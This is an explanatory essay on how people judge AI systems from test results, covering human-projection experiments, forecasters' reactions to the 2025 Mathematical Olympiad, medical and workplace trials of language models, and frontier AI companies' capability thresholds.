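The evidence from a right or wrong answer can be measured as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a strong student gets an easy question right 95 per cent of the time and a hard one 50 per cent of the time, while a weak student manages 75 and 10 per cent. A correct answer to the hard question is then five times as likely to come from the strong student, but a correct answer to the easy one is only about 1.3 times as likely. A wrong answer reveals more on the easy question, which the weak student is five times as likely to miss. An observer who initially thinks the two students equally likely should be 83 per cent confident that she is watching the strong one after a correct answer to the hard question, and 17 per cent confident after a wrong answer to the easy one.

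This reasoning is sound for students. Human projection is the further assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that an observer expects a question to have for an AI as

$$\tilde\delta_A=\lambda\,\delta_H+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where $\delta_H$ is its difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its real difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. An observer can project fully and still believe that the machine is much better than any person. She only has to assume that it finds the same questions hardest.

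To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent of the problems right, and did about as well on those people found hard as on those they found easy.

Participants then tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had answered each one correctly. For every increase of 10 percentage points in difficulty, the estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

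The flatter slope for ChatGPT may just mean that participants thought it was good at mathematics, rather than that they projected only partly. The evidence for this is the slope of −0.35 that Dreyfuss and Raux found among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people.

Next, participants made an estimate for one hard problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different one, and estimated again. A correct answer raised their estimates more if the problem was hard for people, and a wrong answer lowered them more if it was easy for people. The size of the effect implies that estimates for ChatGPT rose about 13 points more after it solved a problem that 87 per cent of people had failed than after it solved one that 7 per cent had failed. On this evidence, a machine that passes a hard professional exam will impress people more than one that passes an easy test,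 even if the two passes are equally weak evidence of other abilities.

The participants' first guesses were reasonable for people who knew nothing about the machine, because how hard a question is for people is often a partial guide to how hard it is for a machine, as it was on the Spanish health exams. The experiment shows that people rely on human difficulty and that doing so misled them about one model from 2023. How badly it would mislead them about a current model depends on that model's pattern of mistakes.

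### Trusting too much and too little

A poor first guess does little harm if people drop it once they see results. To find out whether they do, Dreyfuss and Raux let participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and told them after each whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people, who got 78 per cent of them right, and half were hard, and people got 23 per cent of those right. The AI got 66 per cent of each kind right. Each participant then chose whether a person or the AI would do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would produce 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. Giving the AI everything would produce 13.2.

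Someone who believes in a single scale of ability finds it hard to divide tasks between people and an AI, because she assumes that an AI that beats people on hard problems has more ability and must beat them on easy ones too. When the researchers called the AI "Morgan" and gave it a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 34 per cent of participants gave it all the tasks, compared with 15 per cent when the same AI was described as a "black box". With Morgan, 55 per cent of participants chose the best plan, compared with 73 per cent with the black box.

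Only 117 people took part in this version. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black-box description also reduced over-adoption but did not lead more people to the best plan, apparently because many had misjudged which problems were harder. The researchers then labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school". The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but this did not explain all of the difference in over-adoption.

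Projection can also lead people to reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer from a library checked by people. Most of its answers are very useful, but it sometimes misunderstands the question and gives a good answer to a different one. The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers and then two useless ones. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with information about baby food brands. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless.

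Trust fell after both reasonable and strange mistakes, but the drop was 75 per cent larger after the strange ones. At the end, 49 per cent of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a list of articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about 6) used the chatbot.

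Dreyfuss and Raux consider the extra distrust a mistake, because Dewey's software doesn't measure similarity as people do, so a strange error doesn't indicate that its other answers are bad. That is true of Dewey, but the parents did not know how it worked. If strange errors are more common in bad chatbots than in good ones, as they might well be, the parents made a reasonable inference that happened to be wrong. To settle this, researchers would need to check, across many chatbots, whether those with stranger errors also make more errors.

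### How a better model can serve people worse

How people generalise can also affect which model is most useful to them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The "human generalisation function" is their term for the rule that leads people from the answer they saw to their new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

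When the researchers paired questions at random, most estimates stayed the same, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them. Given one pair that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, so people's generalisations follow a pattern.

If people use a model only where they expect it to succeed, its performance in use is

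$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here $h(x\mid f)$ is question $x$'s share of the work people give model $f$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model answers more questions correctly, but people may also give it different questions as a result.

Vafa and his co-authors illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A can do all arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do all arithmetic and all multivariable calculus but, strangely, no single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Model B can therefore do everything that Model A can, and more. A user who tries Model A sees its limits, gives it only arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees Model B solve a multivariable problem assumes that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal amounts of the three kinds, its performance is

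$$\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot0+\tfrac13\cdot1\approx67\%$$

With 100 questions of each kind, Model B gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while Model A would have given her 100 right answers and no wrong ones. She is worse off with Model B only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, as it might in medicine.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect. They used BERT to predict how confident people would be that a model would answer each question correctly, then scored how well that confidence matched the model's results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 out of 1. At the strictest setting, meant for people who use a model only when they are at least 99 per cent sure it is right, a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 then came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first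 with 0.392.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap is small and rests on BERT's predictions rather than people's actual choices. The scoring also cancels out the number of mistakes a model makes, so at the strictest setting it measures almost only how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. People would doubt GPT-4 slightly less on those questions, but it gets fewer questions wrong. A better model can serve people worse, as the calculus example shows, but the data don't establish that GPT-4 did.

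### Broad impressions and slow corrections

The user in the calculus example assumes that a machine good at one task will be good at others. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people assume this more of machines than of each other. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems whose actual scores in each topic were close to people's.

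Workers who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set, and another person to beat them by 0.8. The other workers saw the real scores after each set and learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but still expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. When the weaker AI systems scored lower than expected in the early sets, these workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

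This expectation has some basis, since a model that outscores other models on one benchmark usually outscores them on others too. But that pattern holds among models, and it doesn't follow that a model which outscores people on art history will also outscore them on mathematics.

People's confidence in an AI system can also carry over from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every trial. People who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant began the next with 3 to 4 points more.

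The researchers' standard of rationality, that people should judge the assistant afresh on each task, seems too strict. Participants did not know how its accuracy varied between tasks, and an assistant that keeps getting grammar wrong may well be a bad assistant overall. In this experiment, though, carrying over their judgement would have misled anyone who went from grammar to pictures.

Within each task, people reacted too little to what they saw. The researchers compared them with a standard formula. If someone starts with belief $p_0$ and holds it as firmly as if it rested on $S$ earlier trials, then after $c$ correct answers and $w$ wrong ones her belief should be

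$$p=\frac{S\,p_0+c}{S+c+w}$$

Someone who starts at 50 per cent with $S=10$ should move to about 55 per cent after one correct answer, and to 70 per cent after nine correct out of ten. Where possible, the researchers worked out $S$ from what participants had said they would believe after one correct or one wrong answer. On average, participants moved about half as far as the formula required.

That average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3 per cent of the reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95 per cent as far as the formula required. Leaving out the unchanged reports is bound to make the reactions look stronger, so the second figure doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention. Some participants may also have become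 slightly more or less confident without bothering to change the number.

People can apply one impression to many tasks and still be slow to revise it, so they can read a lot into one answer and little into ten. In the reanalysis, people were more likely to change their reported belief when the result was far from what they had expected. The parents who saw Dewey's strangest mistakes also reacted sharply, after only two bad answers.

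If this also happens outside the laboratory, a surprising exam pass could raise a buyer's expectations for many kinds of work, and repeated ordinary failures might lower them only slowly. This is conjecture, because none of these researchers followed people from learning of an exam pass through months of using the system.

### Do leaders make the same inferences?

Most participants in these studies were online workers who earned a few dollars and had little reason to investigate further. The studies did not test executives, ministers or investors. A minister can consult advisers or order a trial, which ought to reduce the error. But leaders often see a demonstration the developer has arranged, or hear only that a system has passed, and then they have little to judge the system by except how hard the exam is for people. Gates knew far more about computers than the typical participant, and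 he still took a top mark in biology as a sign that a model could help create medicines.

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent such misjudgements. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which highly trained consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it when they misjudged whether it could do a task. Familiarity with AI may not help much either. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience and generosity. The average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to predict their own choices. People with more experience of AI did no better. This evidence is indirect because the problems had no correct answers.

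### How forecasters reacted to test results

Forecasters are easier to study than ministers because they publish their predictions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had distinguished results that would merely create hype from those that would reveal something new. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) then put the gold medals mostly in the first group.

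The argument depends on which problems came up. The coach of the American team, who rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, put the five that the models solved at 5 to 25 points and the sixth at 50. AI systems had already solved a problem from an American contest rated 30 and one from the previous year's Olympiad rated 40. A model with no new abilities could therefore probably have solved these five, so the likelihood ratio for new abilities is close to 1. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the models had only one attempt at each problem and their five proofs contained no logical gaps.

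Those ratings describe difficulty for people, so this argument also involves some projection from people to models. Epoch AI's analyst partly corrected for that by reading the models' proofs. This was worth doing because, in an independent test of publicly available models, none solved the problem rated 5, the easiest for people, but one solved the problem rated 25. People can solve the easiest problem by picturing a triangle of points and seeing that it keeps its shape when they remove one side. The gold-medal models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step.

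Epoch AI's conclusion is one analyst's judgement. To learn how much forecasters in general changed their minds, someone would have had to survey the same people just before and just after the Olympiad. The regular surveys cover longer periods. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with strong records, whose expectations of AI's impact rose over the nine months to spring 2026. Too much else happened in those months to attribute the rise to any one test.

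The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025, models' benchmark scores had exceeded most of the panel's near-term expectations. Forecasters who repeatedly have to revise in the same direction may be reacting too little to each result, as the participants in the assistant experiment did, but two surveys are not enough to establish that.

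Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that predicting scores is not the hardest part. It analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress.

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
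| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters followed AI closely, and most of their forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly close, except for hacking. But their forecasts of revenue and public concern were much less accurate.

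About half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That half predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do all human work, because some think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

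## Follow-up evidence: what systems that passed tests could then do

AI systems passed tests in several fields long enough ago to give us some evidence of what high scores lead to. By early 2023 language models could pass practice versions of the American medical licensing exam, and in July 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They have also done well on tests of programming and office work. For medicine, paid work and mathematics, we can ask whether systems then showed the ability that people took the test to indicate, and how soon.

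### The Oxford trial

In medicine, the best-known follow-up is a randomised trial by Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They gave these directly to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. On average, the models identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3 per cent.

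The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to investigate the symptoms and decide what to do. They randomly assigned each person to one of the three models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. People with a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group.

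Even if every correct identification came from the model, users made use of its knowledge in only about 36 per cent of the cases it could solve alone (34.5 divided by 94.9). The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. Users often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. One user described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another user with the same symptoms called the headache "terrible", and the model recommended lying down in a dark room. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) adds that users often left the right condition out of their final decision even though the model had named it during the conversation.

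Like laboratory trials that give a chatbot to novices, the trial tested a person and a model together, whereas an exam tests the model alone. The trial's results are therefore much better evidence about whether to offer the public a chatbot than about what the chatbot knows. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers also concluded that simulated conversations fail to predict the problems real users have. This means a developer can't avoid the expense of a trial by having a second chatbot play the patient.

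StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that the participants were only pretending to be patients. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains, and has more reason to keep asking. The models are also old, and newer ones may question users better. But even when the models received the whole scenario directly, without a user involved, they chose the right action little more than half the time, so they were worse at judging what to do than at naming conditions.

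### What an exam question supplies

Sivanathan and his colleagues argue that an examiner has done much of a doctor's work before a model sees the question. The examiner has identified the facts that matter and written them down, while a patient may not know that it matters how suddenly the pain began.

In a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches, AI models given a complete history reached the correct diagnosis 97.5 per cent of the time. When the history contained only a fifth of the information, a careful doctor would have put off a diagnosis and asked more questions. The models put off a diagnosis in just 13.8 per cent of these cases, up from 5.2 per cent with the full history. A licensing exam would not reveal this weakness, because every question on it contains enough information to answer.

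The same gap limits one of the strongest results in the models' favour. In a blinded comparison on real emergency cases, an OpenAI reasoning model working from clinicians' notes outperformed attending physicians at every stage of diagnosis the researchers measured. This is good evidence that a model can offer a useful second opinion on a completed record, but it doesn't show whether the model could have gathered the information in that record from a frightened patient.

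An exam format can also make a model look worse than it is. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined that advice. In response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their accuracy in judging urgency was 6.4 percentage points higher when the cases were written as natural messages than when they were laid out like exam questions. No patients took part, so the test didn't measure how the models would cope when real people leave out information.

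### Trials in clinics

Systems designed to ask questions get better results. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested Google's AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients of a Boston clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, which it uses to choose its next question. Each patient chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched and could stop the conversation.

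Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's records. It was on AMIE's list in 90 per cent of cases and among its top three in 75 per cent. Clinicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, though they found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cheaper.

This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and the clinic had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The doctors could also read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. If the list influenced what they wrote in the records, it would match the final diagnosis more often than it otherwise would.

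No supervisor had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, although Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six. A hundred conversations are too few to rule out a serious problem. If a fraction $p$ of all conversations would need stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 is $(1-p)^{100}$, and this is still 5 per cent when

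$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 3\%$$

The study is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 30,000 in every million conversations.

Users with some medical training seem to get more from a model than the public does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero. Students know which details to pass on and can judge whether an answer is plausible, which may be why they gained so much more than the Oxford participants. But researchers set the cases, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

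The largest of these trials did measure patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with a language model that commented on their notes as they typed, and 51 to work without it.

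Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found that officers with the model wrote better notes. Their notes had 71 per cent higher odds of containing an appropriate treatment plan. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the model group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not establish any benefit to patients' health.

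The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, reported 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with an almost identical tool. If the tool also prevented 16 per cent of treatment failures, that would be 15 of the 94 in the control group, and a difference of about that size often arises by chance.

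The officers may also have failed to act on some of the model's good advice. The experts examined 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92 per cent of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases, and the experts thought that 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Clinicians also act on bad advice. Sivanathan and his colleagues cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which the model gave harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 59 per cent of those cases. Nobody came to harm, but a clinic can't count on its staff to judge correctly which advice to follow.

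More than three years after language models first passed medical exams, they can diagnose very well from a good history and can help trained people do so. There is still little evidence that they make patients healthier, partly because few people have looked for it. Sivanathan and his colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were randomised trials that followed real care as it happened. Hospitals that bought IBM's Watson for cancer care had no such trial to rely on.

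### An exam made of paid work

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) complain in *Agents' Last Exam* that AI systems have passed one celebrated test after another without much visible effect on the economy. In response, they built a harder and more realistic exam, with 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work that people do mainly on computers. The tasks include laying out a circuit board, pricing financial options and moving a running cheetah from one video into another. More than 250 experts contributed, many by submitting projects they had already completed, which had taken them days or weeks.

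The systems tested are agents, which are models connected to software that lets them operate a computer. An agent gets a task description and the input files, and a program compares most of its results with the expert's. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 24.0 per cent of the 152 tasks that Sun and colleagues used. It completed 38.1 per cent of the easiest tier and none of the hardest, where mainstream agents averaged below 1 per cent. The same agent had scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work at a computer's command line.

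Agents have improved quickly since that paper came out in June. Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the test, publishes the later scores in its *Agents' Last Exam* and *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

| Version of the test | Public tasks | Best agent's model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, June 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% |
| Earlier leaderboard, now archived | 147 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% |
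| Version 1.1 | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% |

The rise from 24.0 to 45.9 per cent overstates the improvement, because version 1.1 seems to be easier. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2 per cent of the earlier set but 43.4 per cent of the new one, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 34.2 to 42.6 per cent. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and between them the best score still rose by more than half within months.

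These figures count only perfect results. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4 per cent on version 1.1. An employer might welcome a circuit board layout that needs an hour's correction, but a set of accounts with one wrong total may be worse than none, so neither kind of score measures how useful the agent would be. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, and the rest from problems in carrying it out.

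Sun and colleagues write that passing their exam would show that an agent is ready for sustained work in the profession tested. Their claim has better support than Gates's similar claim about biology, because their tasks are real work, but it still goes too far. They admit only tasks whose results can be checked, so they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" and accept a request to reproduce an existing game. In a games company, somebody has to decide which game is worth making, persuade colleagues and change the plan when players dislike it. The expert who wrote the task has already done that part of the job. A high score would be strong evidence that an agent can carry out well-specified work, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the person who specifies it.

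### More code, fewer extra releases

People use AI more heavily in programming than in any other paid work, so researchers can also study what happens in actual jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

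That is good evidence that the tools helped developers produce more code of acceptable quality. It doesn't measure the AI's ability, because the developers chose what to ask for, checked the results and had been told to produce more. A developer can also easily raise the number of pull requests by splitting one change into two. And the count doesn't measure whether customers got anything they wanted.

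Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

It would be easy to read this as proof that the extra code was worthless, but the same figures could arise if the AI coded perfectly. Suppose that coding takes up a share $s$ of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180 per cent) without speeding up anything else. Releases then rise by 30 per cent if

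$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/2.8}=1.3,\qquad\text{so } s\approx 36\%$$

The other 64 per cent might consist of deciding what to build, reviewing code and talking to customers. Under these assumptions, even an AI that coded instantly would raise releases by only 56 per cent. Some of the extra code may well have been of little use, and we can't work out how much from the three totals. Downloads are an even less direct measure of ability because they depend on how much software people want, and users wouldn't have twice as much time for apps if every developer released twice as many.

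### Mathematics: from a contest to research

The gold-medal models at the 2025 Olympiad each scored 35 points out of 42. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. A year earlier, AlphaProof and its companion program had reached silver standard, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

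Observers had good reasons not to read too much into the medals. Epoch AI's doubts were about the choice of problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won an Olympiad gold medal as a boy, warned that such results also depend heavily on the test conditions. Students who could work as a team, take several days and submit only their best attempts might win gold even if they couldn't earn bronze under the usual rules. We can't fairly compare a model with the contestants unless its developer discloses the test conditions in advance.

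Research also differs from the Olympiad in ways that choosing different contest problems would not change. Olympiad setters know that each problem has a solution and that a gifted teenager can find it within hours using standard methods, whereas a researcher may work on a statement for years without knowing whether it is true.

AI crossed that gap quickly. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which human mathematicians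 had proved in three dimensions only the year before. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, again with AI. It dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The contest milestone therefore came about 15 months before top-tier research. The gold medals did not prove in July 2025 that such research was within the models' reach, since both models had failed to solve the hardest contest problem, but concluding that it was decades away would have been a worse mistake. The pace of progress was a better clue, because systems had gone from silver to gold within a year while needing less time and less human help. Anyone who expected that pace to continue would have been less surprised by what followed.

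### Why mathematics moved faster

A mathematical proof can be checked, and a reliable check makes even a very low success rate useful. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99\%$$

The proof assistant Lean can pick out the one correct proof among about 5,000 attempts, so the failures use up only computing time. A doctor has no equivalent way to check 5,000 suggested treatments for one patient.

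The same check helps with training, as knowing who had won each game did for AlphaGo. The Olympiad and mathematical research also both require proofs, so training that improves one is likely to improve the other. Medical exams, by contrast, mostly involve choosing among listed answers, while clinical work requires taking a patient's history. The results by field in Agents' Last Exam fit this explanation. Two leading models averaged roughly 55 to 85 per cent with partial credit in computational mathematics but less than 25 per cent in education. Sun and colleagues suspect that developers had given the models far more practice on tasks close to coding.

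A proof is complete once it is correct, but medical advice helps only if the patient mentions the right symptom, the clinician accepts the suggestion and the clinic has the drug. Software has to pass review and then find users. Better models can ease some of these difficulties, for example by asking better questions, but hospitals and firms also have to change how they work.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked, and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

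The distinction between verifiable and unverifiable tasks fits mathematics and medicine well, but it doesn't explain everything. Every task in Agents' Last Exam is verifiable, yet the best agent still fails more than half of them. Code is among the easiest products to test, but software releases have lagged far behind code output. Verifiability seems to help most when developers have also trained the system on similar tasks and nobody else has to act on the result.

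Some tasks that are hard to check at first can also become easier to check later. A diagnosis is hard to check when it is made, but Brodeur and colleagues could check AMIE's diagnoses eight weeks later using the patients' records. A developer with millions of such records could train a model on diagnoses that turned out to be right. The developer would still need accurate records from many patients, which are harder to get than another million games of Go.

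### What a before-and-after sequence cannot prove

AI won gold at the Olympiad and then proved major theorems, but this order doesn't show that the Olympiad was a good predictor. More computing power and better training could have produced both results, and the theorems might have come just as soon if no model had entered the contest. The models of late 2026 were also not the ones that had won the medals, so the sequence is better evidence of the field's progress than of what any particular medal-winning model could do.

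To measure how well a test predicts an ability, researchers need systems that failed it as well as systems that passed, and a story about one success includes only a pass. The Oxford trial also lacked a weak model for comparison. StatsChat explains that the researchers chose three models that had recognised nearly every condition when tested alone. None of the three helped users more than ordinary resources did. A weak model might have done no worse, which would mean the score alone predicted nothing, or it might have misled people badly, which would mean a good score was worth having. Colleges have the same problem, because they can't learn from the students they admit how the rejected ones would have done.

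People who believe that medical exams predict medical ability can always say that the benefits to patients are still coming, and no result can refute them unless they name a date, as Caplan did in his bet. People may also be tempted to choose examples after seeing how they turned out. An argument from a single example mostly reflects that choice, since contests look like good predictors in mathematics but useless ones in the case of Deep Blue's win at chess.

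To get a better answer, researchers could take 20 models released within a few months of each other, with a wide range of exam scores, randomly assign several hundred users to each, and see whether the models with higher scores helped people more. In a hospital, a safer first step is to have evaluators see a model's advice on real cases without anyone directly acting on it, which *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls a shadowing study. Such a study could show whether exam scores predict the quality of the advice, but not whether patients and doctors would use it well, which is where much of the benefit was lost in Oxford and perhaps in Kenya.

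## Test scores as triggers in company safety rules and law

A hospital can run a shadowing study before it relies on a model's advice, but a company that fears its next model could help someone make a weapon can't wait to see what happens. The leading AI companies have therefore written rules in advance that set capability thresholds and specify what the company must do when a model reaches one. Someone then has to judge, mostly from tests, whether a model has reached a threshold. This judgment is the decision step in Kane's chain, and the stakes are far higher than when the decision is whether to award course credit.

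### How the companies decide

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' rules. Most describe levels of ability that would pose severe risks without new safeguards, and eight include conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it treats as proxies, and can follow them with slower studies by experts. A group of its leaders then recommends safeguards.

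A score can therefore start this process, but people make the decision. When OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", it cited both test results and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The threshold can also be badly defined. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level for hacking requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might help human hackers enormously before it could do that. Even a perfect test of whether a model can automate attacks would miss the danger from that help.

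Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its tests as early warnings that feed into a wider assessment and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. A review of the framework's current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, argues that the process still depends on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

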